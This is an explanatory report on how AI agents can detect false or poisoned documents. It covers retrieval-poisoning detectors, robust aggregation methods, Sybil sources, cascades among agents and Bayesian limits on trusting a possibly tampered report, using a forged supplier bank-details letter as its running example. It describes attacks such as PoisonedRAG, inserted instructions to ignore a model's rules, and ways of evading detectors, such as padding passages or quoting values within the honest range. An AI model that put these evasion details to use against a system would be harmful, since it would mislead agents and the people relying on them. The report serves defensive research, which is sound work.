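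In simulations of a standard power-grid test system with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker could usually give one chosen quantity a false value by tampering with 10 meters. The attacker must also know the grid's current layout, which changes often, and the meters are usually in protected places. An experienced operator might also notice that a line seems to be carrying an unusual amount of power, even if all the readings agree.

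Ye and colleagues cite earlier work finding that securing a small fraction of the meters can make undetectable attacks much harder. In the three-meter example, protecting only the third is not enough, because an attacker can change the other two so that the readings are 120, 30 and 150, which also add up. If any two are protected, the attacker can change only the remaining one, which produces a mismatch.

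Coordinating false readings helps an attacker avoid detection even when the readings are noisy and the system changes over time. Dong and Teixeira compared two sets of false temperature readings that caused similar errors in the system's estimates. A random set kept the detector's score above the alarm threshold, while a set chosen to avoid detection raised it above the threshold only briefly, when the attack began.

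False data can be hard to detect when it is consistent, either within one document or across several. An agent can catch a changed invoice total by adding up the items, but this check fails if someone also changes an item's price to match. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, three planted sources that cited one another were more persuasive than three that did not.

### What no detector can do

Examining content alone limits what any detector can achieve. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) calls an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can have a recall higher than its false alarm rate. It proves that this happens exactly when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data with and without the attack is zero, meaning that the two have the same distribution. A detector can then do no better than guessing without looking at the data.

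For any kind of data, a detector that uses only content is in effect a list $A$ of the contents it flags. Its recall is the probability that a false item is on the list, and its false alarm rate is the probability that an honest item is on it. If false and honest items have the same distribution, these two probabilities are equal for every list, and the AUROC is 0.5. More computing power or a better model would not change this.

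If the distributions are close without being identical, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how much a detector can achieve:

$$\text{recall} - \text{false alarm rate} \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

When a sack's recorded weight is inflated by 0.05 kg, $D$ is 0.005. The recall of any detector that examines one such record is therefore at most five percentage points above its false alarm rate.

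Bai and colleagues also show that a strictly stealthy attacker in their setting can do no damage. Their attacker falsifies the commands sent to a machine but leaves its sensor readings accurate, so if the false commands made the system behave differently, the readings would change too. But someone who forges a document controls what the agent reads, and an agent with no other source has no equivalent of those accurate readings to reveal the harm.

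Forged letters as a group differ from honest ones. For example, every letter in a bank-details fraud announces a new account, whereas perhaps one honest letter in 200 does. A detector that flagged all such letters would have a recall of 100% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Content can therefore be quite a good guide to which letters an agent should check. But the wording may not help the agent tell a careful forgery from a genuine notice of new bank details.

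The agent needs knowledge from outside those two letters, or reliable provenance, to tell them apart. It could call the supplier on a number the company already has, or check a digital signature that only the supplier can produce. An agent that can work out the answer itself also has outside knowledge, which may be why internal probes did so well on arithmetic.

### Why most alarms can be false

In the earlier example of a folder with 20 poisoned documents in 1,000, most of the detector's flags were on honest documents. The problem gets worse as poisoned documents become rarer. Suppose that only 1% of 10,000 documents are poisoned, and that a detector has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 poisoned documents and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 90 of its 585 alarms are real. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of documents that are poisoned, $r$ the recall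 and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 15\%$$

If only 0.1% of documents are poisoned, under 2% of alarms are real. If 1% are poisoned, improving the recall hardly helps, since even a recall of 100% would raise the share of real alarms only from 15% to 17%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

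The right value for $\pi$ is the share of poisoned documents among those the agent reads, which can be much higher than their share of the whole collection. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested detectors on collections where about 1.5–2.3% of documents were poisoned. Among the documents retrieved for the targeted questions, the share was between 9% and 75%, because attackers write false documents to match particular questions. For a question that nobody has targeted, the share would be close to zero, so nearly every alarm would be false.

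A detector can still be useful when most of its alarms are false. When 1% of documents are poisoned, a flagged document is 15 times as likely to be poisoned as a random one, and checking the 585 flagged documents is easier than checking all 10,000. Kumar and Sahaym use a standard rule, which is to block a document when the probability that it is poisoned is at least $1/(1+\rho)$, where letting a poisoned document through is $\rho$ times as harmful as blocking an honest one. If $\rho$ is 20, the threshold is about 5%, so a flagged document's 15% chance of being poisoned would be enough to block it. If $\rho$ is 1, the probability would have to be at least 50%.

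### Tests on poisoned text

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, tested a detector on several kinds of poisoned text. It screens the documents that a language model retrieves before answering a question, and combines five signals:

- suspicious wording, such as phrases that tell the model to ignore its instructions
- odd formatting, such as too many capitals or repeated text
- contradictions between the two halves of a document
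- contradictions between documents
- a meaning unlike that of the other retrieved documents, judged by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about.

From these, the detector estimates a probability of poisoning, $P$. It then calculates a trust score

$$T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1-P)$$

where $F$ is how well the documents support the model's answer and $C$ is how well they agree with one another. If $P$ is above 0.70, the detector reduces the score further, by up to 40%. It flags anything with a final score below 0.5.

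The main test used short documents from a benchmark called TruthfulQA, each containing a question and its correct answer. The researchers asked 50 questions with clean documents, then asked them again after poisoning 30% of the documents, so each run had about 15 poisoned samples and 85 clean ones. A second test used 40 rules for writing secure software, and the researchers poisoned 12 of them. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the answers in both tests.

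| Kind of poisoning | Recall, general questions | 95% interval | Recall, secure-coding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted instruction | 100% | 79.6–100% | 100% |
| Added contradiction | 53.3% | 30.1–75.2% | 0% |
| Subtle edit, such as a misleading qualifier | 20.0% | 7.0–45.2% | 0% |
| Swapped name or number | 0% | 0–20.4% | 58.3% |

The detector caught every inserted instruction but, on general questions, none of the swapped names and numbers. A swap leaves a normal sentence with no odd phrase or formatting, so the five signals had little to detect. $P$ averaged about 0.99 for inserted instructions but 0.32 for swaps, which is far below the level at which the extra reduction applies.

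Each run had only 15 poisoned samples, so the estimates are imprecise, and the true recall for swaps could be as high as 20%. A repeat run raised the average recall for swaps to 3.3%. Giri and colleagues also counted a poisoned document as missed even if the system had never retrieved it, so these figures may understate the detector's recall on retrieved documents.

The detector was 85% accurate on swaps, but a detector that never flagged anything would score the same, because 85 of the 100 samples were clean.

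On the coding rules, the detector caught 7 of the 12 swaps. Giri and colleagues think it caught them because a changed identifier or value made a rule conflict with related ones. But the detector also flagged 17 of the 68 clean samples (25%), and most of its alarms were false. It caught no contradictions, although it had caught about half in the first test. Which kinds of poisoning were harder to detect therefore depended on the collection, and only inserted instructions were easy to detect in both.

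The false alarm rate also depended on which model wrote the answers. Llama's answers to general questions produced no false alarms in a test that mixed all four kinds of poisoning. When Qwen 3.5 35B wrote the answers, the detector flagged about a quarter of the clean samples. Qwen tended to hedge with phrases such as "Based on the provided context", which made its answers look less well supported by the documents.

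Giri and colleagues conclude that adjusting the threshold or retrieving more documents would not fix the problem with swaps. They suggest giving the detector outside knowledge, such as a database of facts. Their results support this for swaps that leave no contradiction, but a test with such a database would be more convincing.

### Detectors that learn the wrong clue

Published results for some detectors are much better than this. Kumar and Sahaym found that many of these results probably depend on how researchers made the false documents. A common test attack, PoisonedRAG, plants five false passages for each target question, and its software puts the question at the start of every passage. A detector can then do well just by looking for passages that repeat the user's question.

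Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from these passages and changed nothing else. The system still retrieved 93% of them, but several detectors became much worse at catching them. The results come from 40 questions.

| Detector | Missed, question included | Missed, question deleted | False alarm rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for the user's question | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5%, 2.3% |
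| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| Looks for text that a language model finds improbable | 100% | 100% | 0.5%, 0.5% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5%, 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9%, 15.3% |

RAGuard, which relies partly on how closely a passage resembles the question, went from missing about one in five false passages to missing three in four. The passages were just as false as before, so much of its earlier success did not depend on their being false. The detector that looks for improbable text missed every false passage in both cases because they were fluent.

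TrustRAG and RAGDefender performed better. They look for groups of similar passages among the retrieved documents, and the attack had planted five passages making the same claim. This helps against an attacker who floods a collection, but a single forged letter would not form a group. TrustRAG's first stage also removed about one in seven genuine documents.

Length can be another misleading clue. In a medical collection, the false passages were much shorter than the honest ones. When Kumar and Sahaym padded them to a normal length with meaningless text, the share that TrustRAG missed rose from zero to 82.7%. The share missed by a detector they had trained rose from zero to 98.6%. That detector's AUROC was still 0.953 because it scored most poisoned passages higher than honest ones, but nearly all of their scores had fallen below the cut-off. Resetting the cut-off to allow 5% false alarms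 would have reduced the misses to 32.1%, but a developer would first have to notice that the scores had changed.

A high AUROC is therefore not enough to show that a detector will work in use. Of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym examined, 12 gave no false alarm rate at the cut-off the detector would use. At least 8 used false passages that were easy to spot because they contained the question, and another 5 used passages with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. Liu, Wang and colleagues surveyed 118 papers on protecting systems that retrieve documents, and report that most evaluations use attackers who do not adapt to the defence (*Protection Is Not One Event*, 2026). When Kumar and Sahaym tested their own detector against an attacker who did adapt, 97.7% of the poisoned documents got through.

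The study deliberately leaves out how to decide whether a fluent claim from a legitimate source is true. The forged letter in the company folder is an example of this problem.

### Detectors with outside information

The best result on factual edits comes from *RAGShield* (2026), a detector that checks numbers in government documents, such as figures in tax guidance, against other records. Detectors that rely on embeddings tend to miss an altered figure because the passage is still about the same subject, so its embedding barely changes. RAGShield instead extracts each figure, identifies what it refers to and looks it up in a registry built from several sources. It also checks whether the figure has changed plausibly over time.

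In a test with 2,742 passages from the US tax authority, none of 430 attacks succeeded against RAGShield (95% interval 0–1%), while 82% succeeded against defences based on embeddings. RAGShield did better mainly because the registry lets it check the figure itself, whereas Giri and colleagues' detector could compare only the retrieved documents and the model's answer.

RAGShield suits tax figures unusually well because the same official number appears in many places and has a clear meaning. It has trouble with numbers written as words and works only in the field it was built for. It also assumes that most of its sources have not been falsified, so if an attacker falsified most of the sources behind a figure, the registry would be wrong.

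Provenance can be even more informative, but it is easy to overrate in an experiment. When Kumar and Sahaym labelled each document with its source, the labels alone separated poisoned documents from clean ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000). They did not count this as a success because it resulted only from how they had assigned the sources.

A company could give its invoice agent a list of each supplier's confirmed bank details. The agent would then flag every forged letter that gave a new account number. It would also flag every supplier that had really changed banks, so someone would still have to find out which changes were real.

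## Does comparing several sources protect an agent?

An agent with no confirmed record to consult can compare several sources and accept what most of them report. This limits the damage as long as the false sources are a minority. On the open web, though, one person can publish many pages, so an attacker's pages may soon outnumber the accurate ones.

### The mean and the median

Suppose an agent is looking up the usual price of a spare part. Five honest sellers quote £99, £100, £100, £101 and £102, and two false listings quote £1,000. The mean of all seven prices is about £357, far above every honest quote. The median, the middle price when all seven are in order, is £101.

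A single false price can move the mean as far as the attacker likes. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes the same problem in systems where many machines train a model together and a server averages their results. The median is much harder to move because it depends on the order of the prices, not their size. Raising the false listings to £1 million would leave the median at £101. Even adding four false prices of £103 to the five honest ones would move it only to £102.

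The median can rise above every honest price only if at least half of all the prices are false. With six false listings at £1,000 and five honest ones, the median is £1,000, and the attacker could have chosen any other figure. An estimate's breakdown point is the share of false data at which it loses all protection. This is one half for the median but effectively zero for the mean, because one false price can push the mean arbitrarily high, however many honest prices there are.

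### Lies within the honest range

A median within the range of honest prices can still be wrong. If the four false listings quote £102 instead of £103, the median is still £102, and every false price now matches one an honest seller charges. The agent has no outlier to notice, and the company pays 2% more than the honest median of £100.

False sources can do more damage when honest sources disagree. If the five honest sellers quote £80, £90, £100, £110 and £120, four false listings at £120 raise the median from £100 to £120.

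*A Little Is Enough* (2019) exploited this weakness in distributed training, where each machine proposes changes to a shared model and a server combines them. Defences at the time assumed that an attacker had to make large changes to do harm. The paper showed that a few machines could defeat all of those defences by sending small changes in a chosen direction. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025), which studies the same problem, the attacker's machines send the most extreme value that the server's rule will still accept. A forger who knows roughly what honest documents contain could use the same tactic on an agent, though neither paper is about agents reading documents.

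### Answering from each passage separately

Text has no obvious median. "Mount Everest" and "the highest mountain is Everest" are the same answer in different words, and when a model reads ten passages together, one false passage can affect how it interprets the other nine. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a method called RobustRAG to deal with both problems. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means retrieving documents for a model to use in its answer.) They call the approach "isolate-then-aggregate", and its main version works as follows:

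1. A search returns ten passages.
2. The model answers the question ten times, seeing one passage each time, and replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
3. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
4. The software drops keywords that appear in too few answers.
5. The model answers the question again using only the remaining keywords, without any of the passages.

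The cut-off in the fourth step is

$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

where $n$ is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\beta$ to 3. If eight passages produce an answer, the cut-off is 1.6, so a keyword has to appear in at least two answers. Suppose seven answers name Everest, and one false passage makes the model name Mount Fuji. The software drops "Fuji", and it would do so even if the false passage repeated the name a hundred times, because each answer counts only once.

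For multiple-choice questions, the method takes a simple vote among the passages. If nine genuine passages split 6–3 between two answers, one false passage can at most narrow the result to 6–4. The attacker cannot change the outcome if the leading answer's margin among the genuine passages is larger than the number of false passages.

With one false passage among ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a right answer for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions, depending on the model and dataset. Results against actual attacks were better than these minimums. On questions about current events, one false passage made an undefended Mistral-7B, a small open model, give the attacker's answer 80% of the time. The keyword method reduced this to 15%. Answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

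The guarantee assumes that useful honest passages outnumber false ones, and irrelevant passages don't count. If an agent retrieves ten pages and only two of the honest ones answer the question, two false pages are enough to remove the guarantee, even though most of the pages are honest.

Later attacks succeeded more often against this kind of defence. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports that a single false document still succeeded on 43%, 39% and 20% of questions in three datasets. These results don't contradict the guarantee, which never covered most short-answer questions, but the 15% from the earlier test was evidently not an upper limit.

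### Keeping the passages that agree

Reducing each answer to keywords loses a lot of information, especially in longer texts. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole pages instead. One model answers the question from each page separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Software then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with pages that ranked higher in the search. The first model then reads the chosen pages together and writes the final answer.

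When GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies from genuine pages, a judge model scored them 81.0 out of 100 without a defence, 80.1 with this method and 61.2 with RobustRAG. Shen and colleagues used hidden instructions in their main attack tests, but they report similar trends for false facts. Their main guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are false and that the second model rarely misjudges a contradiction.

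Preferring high-ranked pages also assumes that those pages are harder to corrupt. This is reasonable when an attacker has to get a new site into the search results, but less so when the attacker can add a comment to a popular Reddit thread, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with fictional products.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a closer equivalent of the median. A separate model reads the question alone and then with each passage, and software records how each passage changes the model's internal activity. After some processing, each passage becomes a point in a many-dimensional space. The software finds the geometric median, the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. It then removes passages far from the median or from their nearest neighbours, and keeps at most half of the original set.

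With one false passage among ten, this method reduced the attacker's success with Mistral-7B from 40% to 4% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. With two false passages, the attack succeeded less than 14% of the time on all three datasets. With four or more, the model gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one. The method therefore failed before half the passages were false, perhaps because some of the other passages contained little information about the answer.

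The method provably removes every false passage under certain conditions. One is that the false passages lie well away from the honest ones, and Quan and colleagues acknowledge that some may not. A false passage that lies close to the honest ones is like a £102 listing.

In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) wrote five false passages for each question and planted either the one most similar in meaning to the honest passages or the one least similar. With their own defence, the attack succeeded against Llama-8B 23% of the time using the most similar passage and 15% using the least similar. Without the defence, the figures were 42% and 39%.

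Several guarantees in this field are weaker than they seem. *PRA-RAG* (2026) certifies a limit on how far false passages can shift the combined meaning of the retrieved text, but a small shift may still change a number or a name. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) points out that majority-vote guarantees apply when the vote settles one decision. If a system uses votes to choose several documents, a false one can be selected without ranking first.

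### Questions that need several passages

Reading passages separately is a problem when no single passage contains the answer. To name the city where Albert Einstein's university is located, a model may need one passage about Einstein that doesn't name the city and another about the university that doesn't mention Einstein.

Quan and colleagues compared defences on HotpotQA, a dataset of such questions. They measured accuracy with no attack, then planted one false passage among ten and counted how often the model gave the attacker's answer.

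| Model | Measure | No defence | RobustRAG | RAGSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Accuracy, no attack | 73% | 57% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | Attack success | 60% | 30% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy, no attack | 76% | 55% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | 51% | 23% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Accuracy, no attack | 71% | 55% | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Attack success | 61% | 34% | 11% |

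RobustRAG reduced these models' accuracy by 16 to 21 percentage points when nobody was attacking them. RAGSentinel reduced it less, since the model still reads the surviving passages together, but Llama's accuracy fell by 15 points. An operator who rarely faces attacks might get more wrong answers with either defence than without one. Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG for questions that one passage can answer, and suggest splitting a harder question into simpler ones first.

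Dekel and colleagues changed the model's attention, the mechanism by which it relates each word to earlier ones, so that no passage can influence how the model processes another. The model can still draw on all the passages when it writes its answer. With one false passage among five, the attacker's success rate against Llama-8B fell from 68% to 41% on HotpotQA and from 41% to 17% on Natural Questions.

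The defence lowered the accuracy of the three tested models by 3 to 7 points when they were given only the genuine passages needed for each HotpotQA question. A short period of further training on 1,000 examples recovered all of this loss. Customers of a commercial model can't add the defence themselves because it needs access to the model's internals. It also became less effective as the number of false passages increased. When three of the ten passages were false, the attacker still succeeded 67% of the time on HotpotQA, compared with 82% without the defence.

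Avoiding the attacker's answer didn't always produce the right one. In the five-passage HotpotQA test, the attack success rate fell by 27 percentage points, but accuracy rose only from 15% to 23%.

Nearly all these results come from small open models answering one question at a time. An invoice agent has a harder job because it must compare the invoice with the purchase order and the bank details, which it could not do if it had to read each document separately.

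### When many sources are really one

Agreement among sources is informative only if they could have been wrong independently. Suppose three honest sellers each have one page listing a part, at £99, £100 and £102, and one dishonest seller runs four pages that all list it at £130. The median of the seven pages is £130 because the dishonest seller controls more than half of them. If the agent counts each seller once, the dishonest seller supplies only one of four prices, and the median is £101.

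Computer scientists call the creation of many false identities a Sybil attack. Such an attack is easy on the web because the breakdown point depends on the number of pages, and a language model can write another page in seconds. The invented ratings and test reports in Bi and colleagues' experiment exploited the same weakness by making one advertiser's claim look like the findings of several parties.

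Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, tested a subtler attack, in which the attacker invents a measure for comparing products and the research agent may adopt it as a criterion. This made the attacker's product the top choice in 16–28% of reports. Tagging information with its source kept the reports useful, but an attacker could get around the tags by spreading the planted material over several sites.

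Sources can also share an origin without anyone planning it. The WKNA story that the president had died of rabies repeated a joke from Reddit, so an agent that found both would have had only one independent source. An agent can also mistake its own note for a second source if it saved a false claim earlier and no longer has a record of where the claim came from.

A group of pages can mislead even when each page is accurate. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes collections of true documents that all favour one side of a question. Filters that look for outliers or contradictions may miss this bias, because it comes from what the collection leaves out.

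Counting origins can also lead an agent to reject true facts, because many of them have only one. Thousands of pages may give the same tax rate because they all took it from the tax authority. Only a supplier and its bank know for certain that the supplier has changed accounts, so a rule requiring three independent origins would block every genuine letter about a change as well as the forged one. The agent has to consider how reliable the origin is as well as how many there are.

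### Tracing claims to a common origin

In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose software that traces a claim's sources before an agent accepts it. A language model first extracts the claim from an incoming message, along with its evidence and the change it would make to the agent's beliefs. The software then checks records such as sender identities, timestamps and digital signatures, and traces each source to its origin. Sources with the same origin count as shared evidence. If the records are missing or conflict, the software sends the claim for verification before the agent can store it as the basis for an important decision.

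The software also limits how much any one message can change the agent's confidence. The largest permitted change is

$$B = \eta\, Q\,(1-u)(1-r)$$

where $Q$ is the quality and independence of the evidence, $u$ is the uncertainty about the claim, $r$ measures signs of pressure such as urgency or unsupported repetition, and $\eta$ sets the scale. Suppose that $Q$ is 0.5, $u$ is 0.2, $r$ is 0.5 and $\eta$ is 1. The limit is then 0.2. If the agent's confidence is 0.3 and a message would raise it to 0.9, the software lets it rise only to 0.5.

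This formula is a design choice and does not follow from the laws of probability. It alone would not stop an attacker who sends many messages, each with a small effect, so the software also keeps a history and compares the agent's total change in confidence with all the evidence the agent has received.

Li and colleagues tested the system on a GPT-4o-mini agent over four rounds of messages. Some of the 240 attack cases used several sources with related origins or repeated one source's claim, while others changed a claim gradually or built up more confidence than the evidence justified. The attacks matched the legitimate updates in number of apparent sources, apparent strength of evidence and stated reliability.

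| Defence | Unsafe updates accepted | Legitimate updates wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 240 (30.8%) | 0 of 219 |
| List of verified origins | 24 of 240 (10.0%) | 0 of 219 |
| Classifier trained on provenance | 20 of 240 (8.3%) | 10 of 219 (4.6%) |
| Full system without the shared-origin and history checks | 74 of 240 (30.8%) | 0 of 219 |
| Full system | 0 of 240 (0%) | 0 of 219 |

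The full system made no mistakes, with a 95% interval of 0–1.6% for unsafe updates. Without the shared-origin and history checks, it did no better than no defence. Li and colleagues removed both checks together, so their test didn't measure how much the shared-origin check contributed on its own.

The perfect score is also partly due to the test's design, since the attacks were the kinds that the two checks look for. Li and colleagues did not test forged provenance or a corrupted register of sources, and they list both as future work. In Choi and colleagues' attacks, an email body passed for a message from a trusted sender, which suggests that an attacker would try forging provenance first. In a simpler test of 400 attacks on an agent's choice of tools, a plain list of trusted tools blocked every attack, as did the full system.

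### When agents share their conclusions

Asking several agents to discuss a claim may not produce independent opinions. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) warns that agents may share the same corrupted context and amplify its errors together. If they do, the votes of additional agents add no evidence.

The order in which agents speak can matter as much as what they have read. Suppose seven agents must choose between two answers. Two are dishonest and speak first, both giving the wrong answer. Each of the other five has checked a separate source that is right 90% of the time, and believes that everyone else has done the same. The third agent's source probably supports the right answer, but the two earlier reports outweigh it, so the agent goes along with them. Each later agent faces the same situation, so all seven give the wrong answer, even though most of the honest agents probably had evidence against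 it.

If the agents instead write down what they found before hearing from anyone else, the right answer wins the vote whenever at least four of the five honest agents have it. The chance of that is

$$5 \times 0.9^4 \times 0.1 + 0.9^5 \approx 92\%$$

Economists call the first outcome an informational cascade. Real agents don't weigh reports this neatly, but research cited by Li and colleagues found that the pattern of communication among language-model agents affects whether a group amplifies or suppresses an error. False beliefs can also outlast the agents that spread them, as in Yu and colleagues' simulated networks.

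A second agent is more likely to correct an error if it can find evidence that the first one lacked. The checking agent in Zhu and colleagues' experiment searched the same collection as the first agent, which may have limited how much it helped. The experiment tested a reviewer, not a free discussion, so it does not show how often a debate between agents would help.

*Cordon-MAS* proposes controlling what agents pass to one another. Its system converts retrieved text into structured claims before any agent can act on it, and restricts which agents can read which memories. This could stop a persuasive document from influencing every agent directly, but converting a false account number into a structured claim would not correct it.

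In the invoice case, three agents that had all read the forged letter might each approve the payment. A log would show three approvals, but all of them would be based on the same letter. A single agent with access to the supplier's earlier payment records could at least point out that the account had changed.

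## How far should a possibly false report move an agent's confidence?

An agent that has only the supplier's letter can still use Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence, to work out how much weight the letter deserves. It has to estimate how likely the claim was beforehand, how often an honest source would make it, and how likely it is that someone has tampered with the source. The chance of tampering is usually the hardest to estimate, and it limits how confident any single report can make the agent.

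### Bayes' rule for one letter

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1/9. Then

$$\text{odds after the report} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

where the fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio.

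Suppose the agent puts the chance that the supplier has changed banks at 10% before it opens the letter. An honest source reports a change 90% of the time when there has been one and 5% of the time when there hasn't, perhaps because a clerk filed another supplier's notice in the wrong folder. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18. The odds rise from 1/9 to 2, a probability of about 67%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such suppliers, 100 have changed banks, and honest sources report 90 of those changes. They also wrongly report changes for 45 of the 900 suppliers that kept their bank, so only 90 of the 135 reports, or two-thirds, are right. A single report of a rare event therefore leaves considerable doubt even without an attacker.

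### Allowing for tampering

Now let $e$ be the probability that someone has tampered with the source, and assume that a tampered source always reports a change, since that is what a thief wants. The likelihood ratio becomes

$$\frac{(1-e) \times 0.90 + e}{(1-e) \times 0.05 + e}$$

| Chance of tampering, $e$ | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the supplier has changed banks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 67% |
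| 1% | 15.1 | 63% |
| 5% | 9.3 | 51% |
| 20% | 3.8 | 30% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 17% |

Nearly all of the effect comes from the bottom of the fraction, which is how often the agent will see a report when the supplier hasn't moved. A 5% chance of tampering almost doubles this rate, from 5% to 9.75%, while the rate when the supplier has moved only rises from 90% to 90.5%.

The formula also limits how far one report can raise the agent's confidence. The top of the fraction is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and the bottom can't be less than $e$. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed $1/e$. If $e$ is 5%, the limit is 20, and a single report can raise the odds from 1/9 to at most 20/9, which is a probability of 69%. This is true even if the source is always right when nobody has tampered with it. To reach 95% on one report, the agent would need a source with less than about a 0.6% chance of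 tampering.

More detail or a more confident tone does not raise this ceiling, because a forger can supply both. A valid digital signature makes tampering less likely, which lowers $e$ and raises the ceiling.

The figures in the table are slightly too high for someone about to make a payment. They give the chance that the supplier has changed banks, but a thief's letter contains the thief's account number even if the supplier has also changed banks. If honest reports of real changes always give the right number, the chance that the number in the letter belongs to the supplier is 48% instead of 51% when $e$ is 5%, and 23% instead of 30% when $e$ is 20%.

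### A second report

A second report from an independent source multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio again. With $e$ at 5%, two such reports have a combined ratio of about 86, which raises confidence to about 91%. A photocopy of the first letter would read the same whether or not the claim was true, so it has a ratio of 1 and leaves confidence unchanged.

Many real cases fall in between. Two employees may each write a note about the change after reading different emails in the same mailbox. They make their own mistakes independently, but a thief who controls the mailbox can fool both. For $n$ reports that share a single risk of tampering, the ratio is

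$$\frac{(1-e) \times 0.90^n + e}{(1-e) \times 0.05^n + e}$$

which still cannot exceed $1/e$, however many reports there are.

| Reports, all announcing a change ($e$ = 5%) | Separate risks of tampering | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 91% | 63% |
| 3 | 99% | 62% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 46% |

If a thief may control the mailbox that all the reports come through, ten unanimous reports are less convincing than one. Honest sources each independently miss a real change one time in ten, so there is only a 35% chance that all ten would report it. A thief would make all ten report it every time.

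Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect in police identity parades. They used error rates from experiments in which witnesses picked a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of parades are so badly run that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect is 50% likely to be guilty before the parade, confidence in guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses and then declines as more agree. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses provide less evidence of guilt than three.

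Consistent with this reasoning, ancient Jewish law required the Sanhedrin, a court that used 23 judges for most capital cases, to acquit a defendant whom every judge found guilty. Gunn and colleagues' model broadly supports the rule, though they point out that judges who talk to one another do not reach independent verdicts.

Unanimity is suspicious only if honest sources would be expected to disagree now and then. Thousands of sources agree on the name of the German chancellor, and that is no reason to doubt it. If honest sources in the bank example had reported real changes 99.9% of the time instead of 90%, ten unanimous reports would have left confidence at 69%, right at the ceiling. Honest product reviews should include some disagreement, because a real fitness tracker with many customers will have some unhappy ones. Gunn and colleagues' model also simplifies by treating a parade as either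 fair or badly biased. They acknowledge that with milder biases the result depends heavily on how common each degree of bias is.

Agreement on an unusual detail can make reports more credible. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), which is about evidence in court, describes two independent witnesses who tell the same strange story. Each might seem to be lying, but two liars would be unlikely to invent the same story separately, so the accounts support each other. Likewise, two reports that give the same new account number are much stronger evidence than two that only mention a change, provided that they have separate origins, because a single thief would use the same number in both.

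### Why the chance of tampering depends on the claim

Estimating $e$ from the share of a company's documents that turn out to be forged would badly underestimate the risk for bank details, because attackers choose what to falsify. Suppose a thief has access to 1% of a company's supplier folders, each with 1,000 documents, and alters one document in each of those folders. If the thief picked documents at random, the chance that any particular document was false would be 0.001%. If the thief always altered the bank details, the chance would be 1% for those and zero for everything else. The agent could then safely believe a supplier's opening hours while doubting an account number from the same folder.

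False documents cluster around the questions an attacker cares about, as they did in Kumar and Sahaym's tests. Past fraud involving changes of bank details would give a better estimate of $e$ for a bank letter, although few companies have enough cases to measure this well.

Sometimes the attacker also chooses which claim the agent has to judge, and then even the prior probability is of little use. Gunn and colleagues give the example of a security program that checks whether a very large number is prime. About one in a thousand numbers of that size is prime, which is a reasonable prior for a random number. If an adversary supplied the number, the program should treat it as not prime, and the relevant figure is how often a number that isn't prime would pass the check.

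Each round of a standard test lets through at most a quarter of non-primes, so $k$ rounds let through at most $4^{-k}$. But there is also a tiny probability $p$ that a memory fault makes the program accept everything. The chance of accepting a false claim is then

$$4^{-k}(1-p) + p$$

which never falls below $p$, however many rounds the program runs. This is the same limit as the ceiling of $1/e$. Once a shared failure is the main risk, repeating the check is almost useless, and the only way to gain confidence is to make that failure less likely.

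### Reports that honest sources rarely make

The tampering formula is a special case of a result proved by Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. They consider someone who has been told how a source behaves but doesn't fully believe it. If $\sigma$ is the behaviour as described, $\rho$ an alternative, and $\tau$ the person's trust in the description, then the person should apply Bayes' rule to the mixture

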